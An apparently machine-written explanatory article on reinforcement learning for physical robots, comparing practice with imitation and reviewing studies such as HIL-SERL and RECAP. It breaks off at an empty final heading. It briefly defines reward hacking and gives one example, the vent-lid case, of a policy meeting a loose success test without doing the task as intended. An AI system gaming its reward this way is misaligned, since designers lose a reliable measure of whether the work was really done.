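# Real-world reinforcement learning for robot motor skills: its high ceiling, slowness, unsafe exploration and reward hacking

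## How a robot learns a motor skill from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a number called the reward measures how well it did, and a training program adjusts its behaviour so that later attempts earn more reward. In real-world RL, the machine is a physical robot practising on its own hardware, such as a legged robot learning to walk on an actual floor or an arm learning to grasp actual objects. Engineers can also write a robot's controller by hand, train a neural network to copy a person, or have a simulated robot practise instead, and many current systems combine these approaches.

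### The loop, in one small task

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a memory card into its slot on a motherboard. The arm has to line the card up with narrow openings at both ends of the slot and then press down. Slightly too much force tilts the card in the gripper, and too little leaves it half seated.

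Ten times a second, the robot records images from two cameras on its wrist, the position and velocity of the gripper, and the forces acting on it. Together, these measurements are the state, s. The policy, π, is the function that turns the state into the next action, a. Here the policy is a neural network, and the action is a velocity command with three numbers for movement and three for rotation. A lower-level controller converts the command into motor effort and limits it for safety. The network outputs a probability distribution over actions, and the robot samples one, so the same state can lead to slightly different movements on different attempts.

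The robot receives a reward, r, after each action. Luo and colleagues give a positive reward (call it 1) when the card is fully in the slot and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this a sparse reward, because it arrives only when the robot completes the task. An episode is one attempt, from a starting position to success, failure or time-out. For the memory card, it lasts at most 100 steps, or ten seconds. A scripted motion then resets the arm to a starting position, which varies by a few centimetres and a few degrees between episodes. To make resets easy, the task stops just short of the latch that would lock the card in place, so the robot practises a slightly different task from the one a computer builder has in mind.

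While the arm moves, a second program stores every step, keeps adjusting the policy on random samples from that store, and periodically sends the arm a new version. Half of each sample comes from human data, which starts with 20 demonstrations. A person also watches the arm and can take over its controls during an episode (an intervention), and those corrections go into the store too. After an hour and a half of training, the arm inserted the card in all 100 test trials.

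A robot's readings do not capture the full state of the world. *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), a monograph on learning machines that act in the physical world, points out that a robot may see an object's shape and motion without measuring its mass, its friction or how firmly it touches something else. In theory, the policy should then take in the whole history of readings and actions, since an object may have moved because the robot pushed it or because something else did. Many systems instead treat the latest reading as the state and accept the error.

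### What the training maximises

The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

The E stands for an average over everything that varies between episodes: the starting position, the randomness in the policy, and the physics.

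For the memory card, γ is 0.97. A success 40 steps into the episode (four seconds) therefore gives a return of 0.97⁴⁰, or about 0.30, while a success after 80 steps gives about 0.09 and a failure gives 0. Luo and colleagues describe the objective as maximising the probability of success. That is nearly right, but the discount adds a strong preference for speed. A policy that always seats the card in eight seconds has an expected return of 0.09, while one that takes four seconds but fails on half its attempts has an expected return of 0.15. The objective therefore favours the second policy, though few factory managers would. The best policy is both fast and reliable, and training can find it, but the designer's choice of γ determines how the objective trades reliability against speed.

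### Value functions and how they improve a policy

A single reward at the end of an episode gives little information about which of the preceding 40 or 80 movements helped. Value functions provide that information. The Q-function, Q(s, a), estimates the return the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy.

Suppose the card sits exactly over the slot and one more push will seat it. The value of that push is 1. The movement that brought the card into line, one step earlier, is worth 0.97, and a good movement ten steps earlier is worth about 0.74, provided that the policy carries on well. The training program does not have to work this out by hand. It takes a stored step, made up of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′, and nudges Q(s, a) towards the target

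r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is an action that the current policy would choose in s′. The value of each moment thus leans on the estimate for the moment after it. Over many updates the reward at the end spreads backwards through the episode, until even the first approach towards the slot has a usable number attached.

The program then uses the Q-function to improve the policy. For a given state, it finds actions with a higher Q than the policy's current ones and shifts the network's output towards them. If moving a little to the left scores higher than moving straight down, the robot starts to move left more often. The robot then runs the new policy, and the program uses the new episodes to correct the Q-function and improve the policy again.

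Some methods use a simpler value function, V(s), which scores a state but not the action taken in it. An action's advantage is the difference between how it turns out and what V predicted. A positive advantage means the action did better than the policy's average in that state.

### Why the robot has to explore

All of these estimates are based on actions that the robot, or a person controlling it, has already taken, so the Q-function's values for other actions are guesswork. For example, the arm may have found that it can seat the card slowly by dragging it along the slot until it drops in. If it then always took the action with the highest estimate, it might keep dragging cards forever, because no episode would contain the quicker method. Exploration means trying actions whose results are not yet in the data, and every RL system has to balance it against using what already works.

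Sparse rewards make the beginning hard. Until the arm inserts the card once, every return is zero, so promising movements score the same as useless ones. When Luo and colleagues removed both the demonstrations and the corrections, the arm never learned the task. Their full system varies the arm's movements in two ways. The training objective includes an entropy term, a bonus for keeping the policy's actions random, whose weight the program adjusts during training. The person's corrections also carry the arm into parts of the task that random movement would rarely reach.

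### Copying, simulating and learning from records

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy recorded human actions. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a person steers the robot through the task by remote control, the system records camera images and robot readings, and a model learns to predict what the person did next. Because the recordings come from the robot itself, they closely match what it can do. But each one occupies a robot and an operator, the controls are clumsy, and the operator often cannot feel what the gripper touches. The more basic difference from RL is that the training target depends only on how closely the policy's actions match the demonstrator's, not on whether the robot completes the task. Adding human corrections does not change this if the policy only copies them.

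RL in simulation uses the same loop but replaces the arm and the motherboard with a physics program. Each attempt then takes only computing time, and a crash breaks nothing. Engineers transfer the finished policy to the physical robot, which behaves differently from the simulated one. This difference is called the sim-to-real gap. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) notes that most early work in robot RL took this route, apart from a few successes on hardware, and that substantial progress on walking and manipulation through direct practice is more recent.

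Offline RL keeps the reward and the value function but learns from a fixed set of recorded data. The robot does not move during training, so it cannot cause an accident. However, the value function may give a high score to an action missing from the data, and no new attempt corrects the error. The Shanghai researchers therefore recommend keeping the policy close to behaviour that the data support. In real-world RL, the robot eventually tries the overrated action and does badly, which lowers the estimate but can also cause harm.

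### Practice on top of a pretrained policy

In recent work, the robot often starts from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers usually build a VLA by taking a model trained on very large numbers of web images and texts and training it further on robot demonstrations. The web training gives the policy some understanding of what objects are and what words refer to, but not the motor skill, so a VLA can interpret "open the bottle" correctly and still fumble the cap.

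*π\*0.6*, a study from the company Physical Intelligence (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), used practice to improve a vision-language-action model (VLA) on laundry folding, box assembly and espresso making. In its method, called RECAP, robots run the current policy for a batch of episodes. People label each episode as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. Each step earns a reward of −1, except the last, which earns 0 if the episode succeeded and a large penalty if it failed. The value function therefore learns to predict, in effect, how many steps remain until success.

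The advantage of a stretch of movement is the difference between the progress the robot made and the time it took. If the value function predicts 300 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 220, the robot has made 80 steps of progress in 50 steps of time, an advantage of +30. RECAP marks each action as positive if its advantage passes a threshold and negative otherwise, then trains the VLA on all the data with that mark as extra input text. Human corrections always count as positive. During deployment, the input is fixed at "positive", so the policy produces the kind of action that was associated with better results. The policy learns between batches, and Amin and colleagues found that a single round often brought a large improvement.

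Other groups have adopted this pattern. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to humanoid robots in shops, arguing that a policy trained only on demonstrations can be no better than its data. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) pairs a large VLA with a small "edit" policy so the robot can react quickly in tasks such as balancing a ball.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a borderline case of RL in which up to 96 robots pool their attempts. After an initial phase of expert teaching, people only provide resets and label each attempt a success or failure. Training copies the actions from successful attempts, with extra weight on segments that resemble the last seconds before a failure in another attempt. The method has no value function, but the labels serve as the reward because they determine which attempts are copied.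 On a phone-packaging task, the method raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%.

### Where the reward comes from

In a computer game the program keeps the score. A physical robot has no such program, and somebody has to build one.

The most direct source of reward is a person who watches and labels each episode, as in RECAP and the fleet experiment, but this takes labour throughout training. A sensor needs less labour, and the Shanghai team favour quantities that an engineer can check independently, such as a change in mass, an error in position or a peak force.

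Engineers often combine such readings in a written rule. The same monograph gives a general form for the reward at each step, which adds credit for reaching the goal and for progress towards it, and subtracts a safety penalty and an energy penalty. The designer chooses the weight of each term. Adding intermediate rewards is called reward shaping, and it lets the robot start learning long before its first success. However, Lee and colleagues describe hand-written rewards as brittle and say that people tune them through extensive trial and error. Even Luo and colleagues, who mostly avoid shaping, subtract a small amount for each gripper action in grasping tasks to stop the policy from opening and closing the gripper needlessly.

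The remaining option is a model that takes images as input. The memory card task uses a success classifier, a small model trained to detect from sensor data whether the robot has completed one particular task. To train such a classifier, Luo and colleagues typically collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. The memory card classifier was right on 97% of its evaluation data. A visual reward model is more general. The one Lee and colleagues trained works for tasks on many different robots. It takes a video of the whole episode and the written instruction, and returns a progress score from 1 to 5.

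None of these rewards measures whether the task was done as intended, so the training program always optimises a stand-in. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Physical AI*, give the example of a robot washing a cup. Every washing motion may succeed while the cup stays dirty, so cleanliness needs its own observable test. The memory card task has the same problem. The classifier uses the card's appearance in two wrist cameras, but the card is inserted to make the computer run. Luo and colleagues did check that the computer ran by booting it after the full assembly, but a boot test after every ten-second episode would be impractical.

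Real-world RL has a high ceiling because a robot that learns from its own results can in principle outperform both the people who demonstrated the task and the engineers who would otherwise have programmed it. Learning is slow because every attempt takes time on a physical robot, and often a person's time as well. Exploration is dangerous because an untried action may break the part, damage the robot or injure a bystander. Policies also exploit their rewards, obtaining high scores in ways that do not achieve what the designer wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

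## Why practice on the real robot can beat imitation

Behaviour cloning and RL can train the same neural network on the same robot and still produce different policies, because they score the network differently. Behaviour cloning makes the demonstrator's recorded actions as probable as possible. In symbols, it maximises

E[ log π(a | s) ]

where the average runs over the states s and actions a in the demonstrations. RL maximises the expected return J(π), which depends on whether the memory card ends up in the slot.

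The case for a higher ceiling begins with a piece of logic. Let Π be the set of all policies that the network can represent. The cloned policy belongs to this set, so the best policy in the set must earn at least as high a return:

max J(π) ≥ J(π_clone), where π ranges over Π

The inequality always holds, but the difference may be tiny, training may never find the best policy, and J measures only what the designer put into the reward. Roboticists who expect a large difference in practice have more specific reasons, which concern the demonstrators, the way copying errors add up, the pressure to be fast, and the hardware.

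### What a copy inherits

A policy that copies a demonstrator perfectly is only as good as the demonstrator. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) call this limit the "imitation ceiling" in *RL-100*. The ceiling can be low because a remote-controlled arm responds late, so people move it slowly and cautiously, and the policy learns to move slowly too.

In *KinetIQ Ascend*, a June 2026 account of its own product, the robot company Humanoid describes two further weaknesses of imitation. Demonstrations mostly show good behaviour, so a cloned policy learns little about which actions lead to failure. The operator may also act on information the network lacks, such as a memory of something that happened a minute ago. Cloning can then tie the action to a visible detail that merely accompanied the real cause, an error called causal confusion. The policy looks competent until that detail changes. If it changes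 during practice, the policy fails, and the failures lower the estimated value of the actions that caused them.

Cloning also doesn't reward speed. If the demonstrator took 100 steps, cloning trains the policy to reproduce a 100-step movement. In RL, the discount makes earlier success worth more, even when it is milder than for the memory card. With γ = 0.99, a success is worth 0.55 at step 60 and 0.37 at step 100, so saving 40 steps raises the return by about half.

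Finally, the robot practises with the motors and contacts that it will have at work. A gripper has a maximum closing speed, and objects take time to fall and settle. Humanoid reports that when engineers replay a cloned policy's commands faster, the arm starts to pull back before the gripper has closed. A robot that practises at the higher speed can learn from those missed grasps and adjust its timing to its particular gripper. Practice in simulation shares the other advantages of RL, but it only models the motors and contacts.

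### How copying errors add up

A cloned policy makes small errors, and an error can carry the robot into a situation that no demonstration covers, where further errors become more likely. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell put a bound on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Suppose that a task lasts T steps and that each step costs between 0 and 1. In the states that the demonstrator visits, the cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε. Its total expected cost C then satisfies

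C(π_clone) ≤ C(π_demonstrator) + T²ε

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short derivation of the quadratic growth. If the robot has probability ε of making a mistake at each of T steps, its first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. In the worst case it never recovers, and all T − t + 1 remaining steps count as errors. The expected number of errors therefore grows roughly with T² until it approaches its maximum of T.

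A robot that makes an average of one mistake per 1,000 steps will make at least one mistake in about 18% of 200-step tasks (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). If every mistake ends the attempt, the expected loss is about 19 of the 200 steps. For a 400-step task it is about 70 steps, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

A policy can recover from many mistakes, though, if it has learned how. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger to train it to do so. The policy controls the robot, an expert supplies the right action for each state it reaches, and the program adds these answers to the training data and retrains the policy. The extra cost is then at most about uTε, where ε is now measured over the states that the policy itself visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is five steps, the policy loses at most about one step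 on average in the 200-step task.

DAgger trains on the situations that the robot gets itself into, but it is still imitation, because an expert supplies the correct actions. Compounding error is therefore a reason to train on those situations, as real-world RL also does, but it is not by itself a reason to use a reward. A fair comparison between RL and imitation has to give the imitating policy corrections as well.

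However, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning with the logarithmic score given above need not require more demonstrations for longer tasks. The result assumes that the total reward per episode stays within a fixed range, that the network can represent the demonstrator, and that the same network acts at every step. Their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agreed with the theory.

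Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, object that such results require matching the expert more closely than is possible when actions are continuous, as motor commands are. They proved that the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. In one simulated example, sending no commands eventually worked better than any learned policy.

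The same authors also identify ways to avoid this problem. Policies that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) can avoid the exponential growth in their example, and so can diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Both are common in current robots. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also help. The problem is unavoidable for methods that learn from demonstrations alone, including offline RL, only in unstable systems, where small disturbances grow. So a well-designed policy trained by imitation won't necessarily fail at a long task, and experiments are needed to measure how much practice adds.

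### The same human data, copied or practised

The most informative comparison comes from a 2025 *Science Robotics* paper by Luo and colleagues, whose system, HIL-SERL, also learned the memory card task. For most tasks, their imitation baseline was a version of DAgger in which a person watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. Both methods had the same number of demonstrations and episodes, and a comparable number of interventions. The imitating policy copied the person's corrections, while HIL-SERL used them as experience for RL.

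Across twelve tasks, with 100 test trials each, the imitation policies succeeded 49.7% of the time on average and the RL policies 100%. The average time per attempt fell from 9.6 to 5.4 seconds. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for all but one task.

On the memory card insertion task, imitation succeeded 29% of the time and took 8.3 seconds, while RL succeeded 100% of the time and took 4.8 seconds. Luo and colleagues also trained a diffusion policy for this task on 200 demonstrations, ten times as many as HIL-SERL started with. Diffusion policies should suffer less from compounding error, but this one succeeded only 27% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the task requiring continuous reaction to what the cameras show more than accurate recall of a movement.

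They also plotted where the gripper went during training. Under RL, the paths gradually formed a funnel that narrowed towards the slot, while the imitation policy's paths stayed more spread out. Inside the funnel, the Q-function learned to assign clearly higher values to good movements than to bad ones, so the policy had learned how to get back on course from the places it visited.

The timing belt was the hardest task for both methods. Two arms have to thread a flexible belt over two pulleys while adjusting a tensioner at the right moment. Imitation succeeded in 2 of 100 trials. After six hours of training, RL succeeded in all 100, though it was only slightly faster than imitation's two successes (7.2 seconds against 9.1).

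In another task, the robot uses a whip to knock one block out of a Jenga tower without toppling it. The whip bends and moves too fast for anyone to predict its path accurately, and correcting the stroke midway is impractical. RL that started from 30 demonstrations succeeded 100% of the time, while a policy trained to imitate 50 demonstrations succeeded 8% of the time. More demonstrations would probably not have closed the gap in the whip task, because in a similarly fast task, flipping an object in a pan, imitation reached 47% with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200.

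This design measures how well each method performs for a given amount of human effort. HIL-SERL gets more information, however, because it also learns from rewards and from the robot's own actions, good and bad. This is RL's advantage according to the ceiling argument, and it was large on these tasks.

### Results on longer tasks and at work stations

Lei and colleagues trained robots on eight tasks, including pouring, folding towels and folding boxes. They first trained each policy to imitate demonstrations, then improved it through several rounds of offline RL on a growing store of its own attempts, and finally updated it continually during a short period of practice. Imitation averaged 45.3% success from camera images and 67.8% from three-dimensional point data. The offline rounds raised the average to 91.8%, and the final practice raised it to 100%. Box folding rose from 48% with the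 better imitation method to 96% and then 100%.

In the same study, the robot outperformed the expert who had recorded the demonstrations. In the time the robot took to push a T-shaped block into position 20 times, the expert did it 17 times and a beginner 13 times. However, the people were working by remote control, and a person may do far better by hand. In tabletop bowling, the robot succeeded in all 25 attempts, while human players succeeded in 14 out of 25.

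The robots practised for about 12 hours per task, after less than two hours of demonstrations. Lei and colleagues did not give the imitating policies another 12 hours of demonstrations, so their figures show how far practice can improve a policy but do not separate the effect of the reward from that of extra data. Even a robot that succeeds in 50 trials out of 50 could have a true failure rate of almost 6% (at 95% confidence), or 3% after 100 out of 100.

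Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence applied their method RECAP to a much larger pretrained policy. Practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate for folding assorted laundry and making espresso, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations for the task. Success exceeded 90% on every task except the assorted laundry, and one espresso run lasted 13 hours.

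Two of their smaller experiments isolate the effect of practice, because they involved no human corrections. In the first, four robots folded T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 attempts, and successes per hour rose by 50%. In the second, the team tried to stop the robot from folding T-shirts with the collar facing down, as the original policy often did. They counted such shirts as failures, and after two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Practice does not guarantee steady improvement, though. On box assembly, successes per hour first fell and then doubled after the second round. When the team trained on the T-shirt data with two other RL algorithms, the policies hardly improved on the one trained from demonstrations.

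Humanoid ran RL around the clock on two-armed robots whose policies had first learned by behaviour cloning. It reports these results:

| Task | Robot time | Completed per hour | Success rate | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving steel bearing rings from a bin to a conveyor | about 5 days | 291 → 412 rings | 60% → 67% of grasps | 27.2 → 19.5 s |
| Picking a bottle and handing it to a person | about 3 days | up 85% | 80% → 98% | down 35% |
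| Lifting a tote (a storage box) with both arms | about 4 days | 122 → 279 totes | 77.6% → 98.9% | 22.9 → 12.8 s |

The improvement with the rings came mostly from speed. A third of the grasps still failed, but the robot now moved at one and a half times the speed of the demonstrations and could retry quickly. It had practised only the picking stage, yet it also carried the rings to the conveyor at the higher speed. The bottle policy's successes per hour also rose on objects it had not practised with, by 40% for snack cans and 13% for small soft bags.

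Humanoid has its robots run about 10% of episodes with a frozen copy of the policy from before RL, which helps separate the effect of training from changes in the environment. In one training run, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to about 0.75, but the frozen policy's reward rose just as much. Something in the environment had drifted and made the task easier, and RL had added nothing. Anyone comparing only the first day with the last would have attributed the whole increase to training. Humanoid says it measured all its published gains against a frozen policy running at the same time.

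This check rules out drift, but it does not show what several more days of demonstrations would have achieved, and the company is reporting on its own product. The 98.9% success rate is also below the company's target of 99.9%. At the reported speed, the robot still fails about three lifts an hour, compared with one every three and a half hours at the target rate. Humanoid expects to reach the target with more robot time, because its real training curve has so far followed a simulated one that later reached 100%.

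### Copies that outdo their demonstrators

Combining the strengths of several demonstrators can raise the ceiling on imitation. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, used recordings from several people and estimated how skilled each person was at each part of the task. If one person grasps well and another places well, a policy can imitate each where that person is strongest. Their policies could outperform the best single demonstrator, and they beat competing imitation methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average.

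Speed is even easier to improve without RL. *SAIL* (2025) describes a system that runs cloned policies on real robots up to 3.2 times faster than the demonstrations, slowing down for complicated movements. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) shortens the demonstrations before training, mainly where the exact action matters least. The resulting policies ran up to three times faster, and some also succeeded more often, because a shorter task involves fewer decisions that could go wrong.

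*Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) takes the pace from other demonstrators who perform similar movements faster. Its policy stacks three cups 4.2 times faster than SAIL's reported time of 14.7 seconds and succeeds more than twice as often. Training only on the fastest recordings was much less effective. In one collection, those recordings were 1.5 times as fast as the average, but the resulting policy ran only 1.07 times faster.

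Speed alone is therefore weak evidence for RL. The average speed-up in the HIL-SERL experiments was 1.8 times, less than the best results from sped-up imitation, although the tasks differ and this compares an average with best results. RL's advantage is that it can correct the failures that extra speed causes. Humanoid had already tried speeding up its training data, which failed when pushed too far. Its ring policy also began to miss grasps when engineers only raised the speed, but the grasps recovered after practice at the higher speed. *SpeedTuning* (2026) combines imitation with RL by letting a cloned policy choose the movements while RL learns only how fast to execute them, which gave speed-ups of more than 2.4 times.

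A policy can also outperform its demonstrations by copying the robot's own successful attempts, as in the fleet experiment on phone packaging, but the success labels then act as a reward. The ceiling argument therefore depends on whether training uses information about results.

### Where practice stalls

RL usually improves a policy through small changes, so it can get stuck in a local optimum, a way of doing the task that every small change makes worse even though a quite different way would be better. One purpose of the human interventions in HIL-SERL is to move the robot out of local optima. Luo and colleagues tested RL without these interventions, using 200 demonstrations for each task. It still reached 100% on flipping the object, but only 48% on the memory card and 0% on fitting a panel to a car dashboard. Plain behaviour cloning reached 35% on the dashboard, although its ceiling is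 lower in theory.

Other systems have the same limitation. Amin and colleagues call their exploration "largely greedy" because it relies on random variation in the policy and on human corrections. Humanoid found that random variation explores only nearby movements, so Humanoid raises the robot's speed in stages. In one run, the average reward fell from about 0.8 to 0.4 when the speed first increased, then recovered before the next increase. Without the intermediate stage, the robot performed too poorly at the top speed for RL to reliably recover.

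HIL-SERL's perfect scores have also proved hard to reproduce on other tasks. HIL-SERL averaged 58.0% on five tasks in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026), it scored high on insertions but never succeeded on two versions of a cable task. In *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026), where the starting positions varied widely, it averaged 40% on three tasks.

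| Study | Training time | HIL-SERL's success rate by task |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 23 to 143 minutes | pressing 85%, insertion 73%, picking 67%, picking and placing 55%, assembly 10% |
| Iavorskaia and colleagues | 20 or 45 minutes | easy peg 100%, hard peg 94%, vent lid 84%, cable with two cameras 0%, cable with three cameras 0% |
| *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* | 160 minutes | tennis ball 60%, banana 60%, pot 0% |

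All three studies propose a competing method, so their authors had more reason to tune their own system than HIL-SERL. Some of the training times were also short. The cable task, which requires the robot to lead a cable around an obstacle and then plug it in, got 45 minutes of training, while Luo and colleagues trained on their timing belt task for six hours. But training time does not explain everything, because the assembly task in the study by Liu and colleagues got more than two hours and still reached only 10%.

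The researchers concluded that a robot can learn the wrong lesson from a successful episode. Suppose the robot moves in the wrong direction, a person takes over, and the episode ends in success. The reward then spreads backwards through the whole episode and raises the value of the wrong movement too. When the researchers reduced the credit for movements leading up to a human takeover, the average success rate rose from 58.0% to 82.5%.

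*HiL-ResRL* (2026) reports that HIL-SERL levelled off early on tasks that require precise position and orientation at the same time. Lei and colleagues had already noted that the original experiments often restricted how the wrist could turn and concentrated on short tasks. By contrast, *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how long HIL-SERL and a newer system take to reach 100% success on six real tasks. Complete success is therefore repeatable on some well-defined tasks, but an engineer should not expect it from HIL-SERL on a new one.

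Imitation can also be the better choice within a fixed budget. For the cable task, Iavorskaia and colleagues spent about an hour collecting 100 demonstrations. ACT, an imitation method that uses action chunking, then reached 80% with two cameras and 92% with three, while HIL-SERL had reached 0%. Their own method keeps an ACT policy trained on only 20 demonstrations and uses RL, with a person intervening, to learn corrections to it. It reached 88% and 100%.

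Practice sometimes fails to improve a policy that already imitates demonstrations well. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) describes an effort to improve a chess-playing robot policy using its own graded attempts. Three RECAP-style variants only matched behaviour cloning, and about 1,000 attempts with human coaching brought no consistent gain. A small network trained by RL to correct the policy's movements did not raise the success rate in any of four runs.

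### When the higher ceiling is real

The reward has to cover everything that matters about the task. In the experiments by Iavorskaia and colleagues, a robot had to fit a vent lid by inserting one edge and then the other. HIL-SERL did this in 84% of trials. In the other 16% it pushed the lid through the opening without following that order, which could damage the parts. Under a looser definition of success, it would have scored 100%. A demonstrator who fits the lid properly shows the correct order without anyone having to write it down, so imitation can do better on requirements that the designer forgot to reward.

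The sensors and the network also limit performance, because RL can do no better than the best policy in Π, and more practice can't make up for a missing measurement that the task requires. Even the method that solved the cable task did better with a third camera that showed the obstacle. In one comparison in *HiL-ResRL*, the success rate was 93% with force measurements and 50% without them.

The demonstrations must also leave room for improvement. Luo and colleagues' imitation policy could already fasten a cable in a clip 95% of the time, so RL could add only five percentage points, although it did cut the time from 7.2 to 4.2 seconds. The gains were largest on tasks that people demonstrate poorly, such as using the whip, or where success depends on quick reactions to contact.

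Finally, the return is an average over the conditions in which the robot practised. Lei and colleagues' policies coped well with many changes. Without further training, they succeeded in 90% of trials when water replaced nuts in the pouring task, and in 80% when a towel had an unfamiliar shape. The robot poured successfully into a new container in only 60% of trials, even after additional training.

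Under these conditions, and with enough practice and human guidance to get past local optima, RL on the real robot can outperform both its demonstrators and the best policy that imitates them. The evidence for this is strongest on short, well-defined tasks with a clear test of success, such as inserting a part.

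## Why learning is slow, and how training time has been cut

HIL-SERL needed one to six hours of practice per task and Humanoid's robots needed three to five days, both of which are fast by the field's standards. Many methods that shorten training reduce one kind of time but increase another, so it helps to distinguish three kinds. Robot time is the total hours that all the robots spend on the task. Human time is the hours that people spend demonstrating, correcting, labelling and resetting. Elapsed time runs from the start of training to the finished policy.

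### Where the time goes

Engineers can run a simulation faster than real time, restart it at once and make thousands of copies. They can do none of this with physical robots, as Zang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *USER*, which describes a software system for training on hardware.

The robot that inserts the memory card acts ten times a second, so it records at most 36,000 steps an hour. Training in simulation often uses far more. *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (Ankile, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training a simulated two-armed robot to put a lid on a box. PPO, an algorithm often used in simulation, took about 40 million steps. At that simulation's rate of 20 steps a second, one physical robot would have to move for 23 days without a pause. The paper's method took 200,000 steps, or just under three hours at the same rate.

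Resetting the scene between attempts also takes time. In the 96-robot experiment in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the median attempt at packing a phone lasted 3.2 minutes, but a robot typically started a new attempt every 4.1 minutes. Outside the lunch break, an average of 65 robots were working on an attempt at any moment. The others were mostly waiting for a person to reset the scene, since faults accounted for only 1.3% of robot time.

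Some tasks are much easier to reset than others. After inserting a memory card, a robot can pull it out again with a scripted motion, and a walking robot can keep walking without a reset. But after a robot folds a towel, either a person has to unfold it or a second policy has to be trained to do so.

The robot may also have to wait for the computer. Ankile and colleagues update their networks several times for every step the robot takes, and found that these updates took longer than collecting the data. They ran training and data collection as separate processes so that the computer could train while a person reset the scene. Zang and colleagues likewise separate the processes throughout their system, letting robots, training and data transfer each run at their own pace.

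### Counting attempts

Suppose one attempt and its reset take 15 seconds, so the robot makes 240 attempts an hour. If random movement completes the task once in 1,000 attempts, the first reward takes a little over four hours on average. There is a 37% chance that the robot will have received no reward by then.

If demonstrations raise the chance of success to one in ten, the first reward takes ten attempts on average, or two and a half minutes. The robot then has a 95% chance of earning it within 29 attempts, or about seven minutes.

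Testing a finished policy can take longer than training it. If the policy fails with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs enough successes to make such a run unlikely at a failure rate of 0.1%:

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

At 240 attempts an hour, about 3,000 attempts without a failure take 12.5 hours. If the robot fails once, the tester needs about 4,740 attempts in total, or nearly 20 hours.

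The test is also hard to pass. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 attempts without a failure. Any further training produces a different policy, so strictly speaking the count starts again. Humanoid's target of 99.9% success is the same threshold, whereas Luo and colleagues tested each HIL-SERL policy 100 times.

### How the number of samples grows with the task

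The example above assumes a fixed chance of success. Learning theory addresses a more general question: how much experience does a learner need to find good actions everywhere? In *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2012), Azar, Munos and Kappen proved one of the standard results. Let N be the number of states multiplied by the number of actions, and γ the discount factor. To estimate the best achievable Q-values to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, a learner needs a number of samples that grows as

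N log(N/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

They also proved that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The result assumes a finite number of states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a learner that can sample the outcome of any action in any state. A physical robot has to reach a state before it can try an action there, so the formula leaves out the time that exploration takes.

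The formula includes the horizon as 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. This is 33 steps for γ = 0.97 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. The formula cubes this term, so tripling the horizon multiplies the number of samples by 27. The number of states grows even faster, because if a program divides each coordinate into ten levels, every additional coordinate multiplies the states by ten.

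Applied literally to the memory card task, the formula gives far too high an estimate. Six coordinates for the gripper's position and rotation, at ten levels each, make a million states, and six velocity commands with three settings each make 729 actions. With γ = 0.97 and ε = 0.1, and without the logarithm and constants, the formula gives about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ samples, which would take more than eight million years to collect at ten steps a second. The real robot learned the task in an hour and a half, which is at most 54,000 steps.

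Learning can be faster than the worst case because the task has structure. Nearby positions call for similar movements, so a neural network that learns from one step also updates its estimates for many other states. Demonstrations also keep the robot near the slot, so it never has to visit most of the million states.

The formula is therefore useless for predicting training time, but it shows which changes make a task harder. Luo and colleagues use this theory to explain why practice on real robots becomes impractical once a task is large enough, and why they involve a person in the training.

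### From months to minutes

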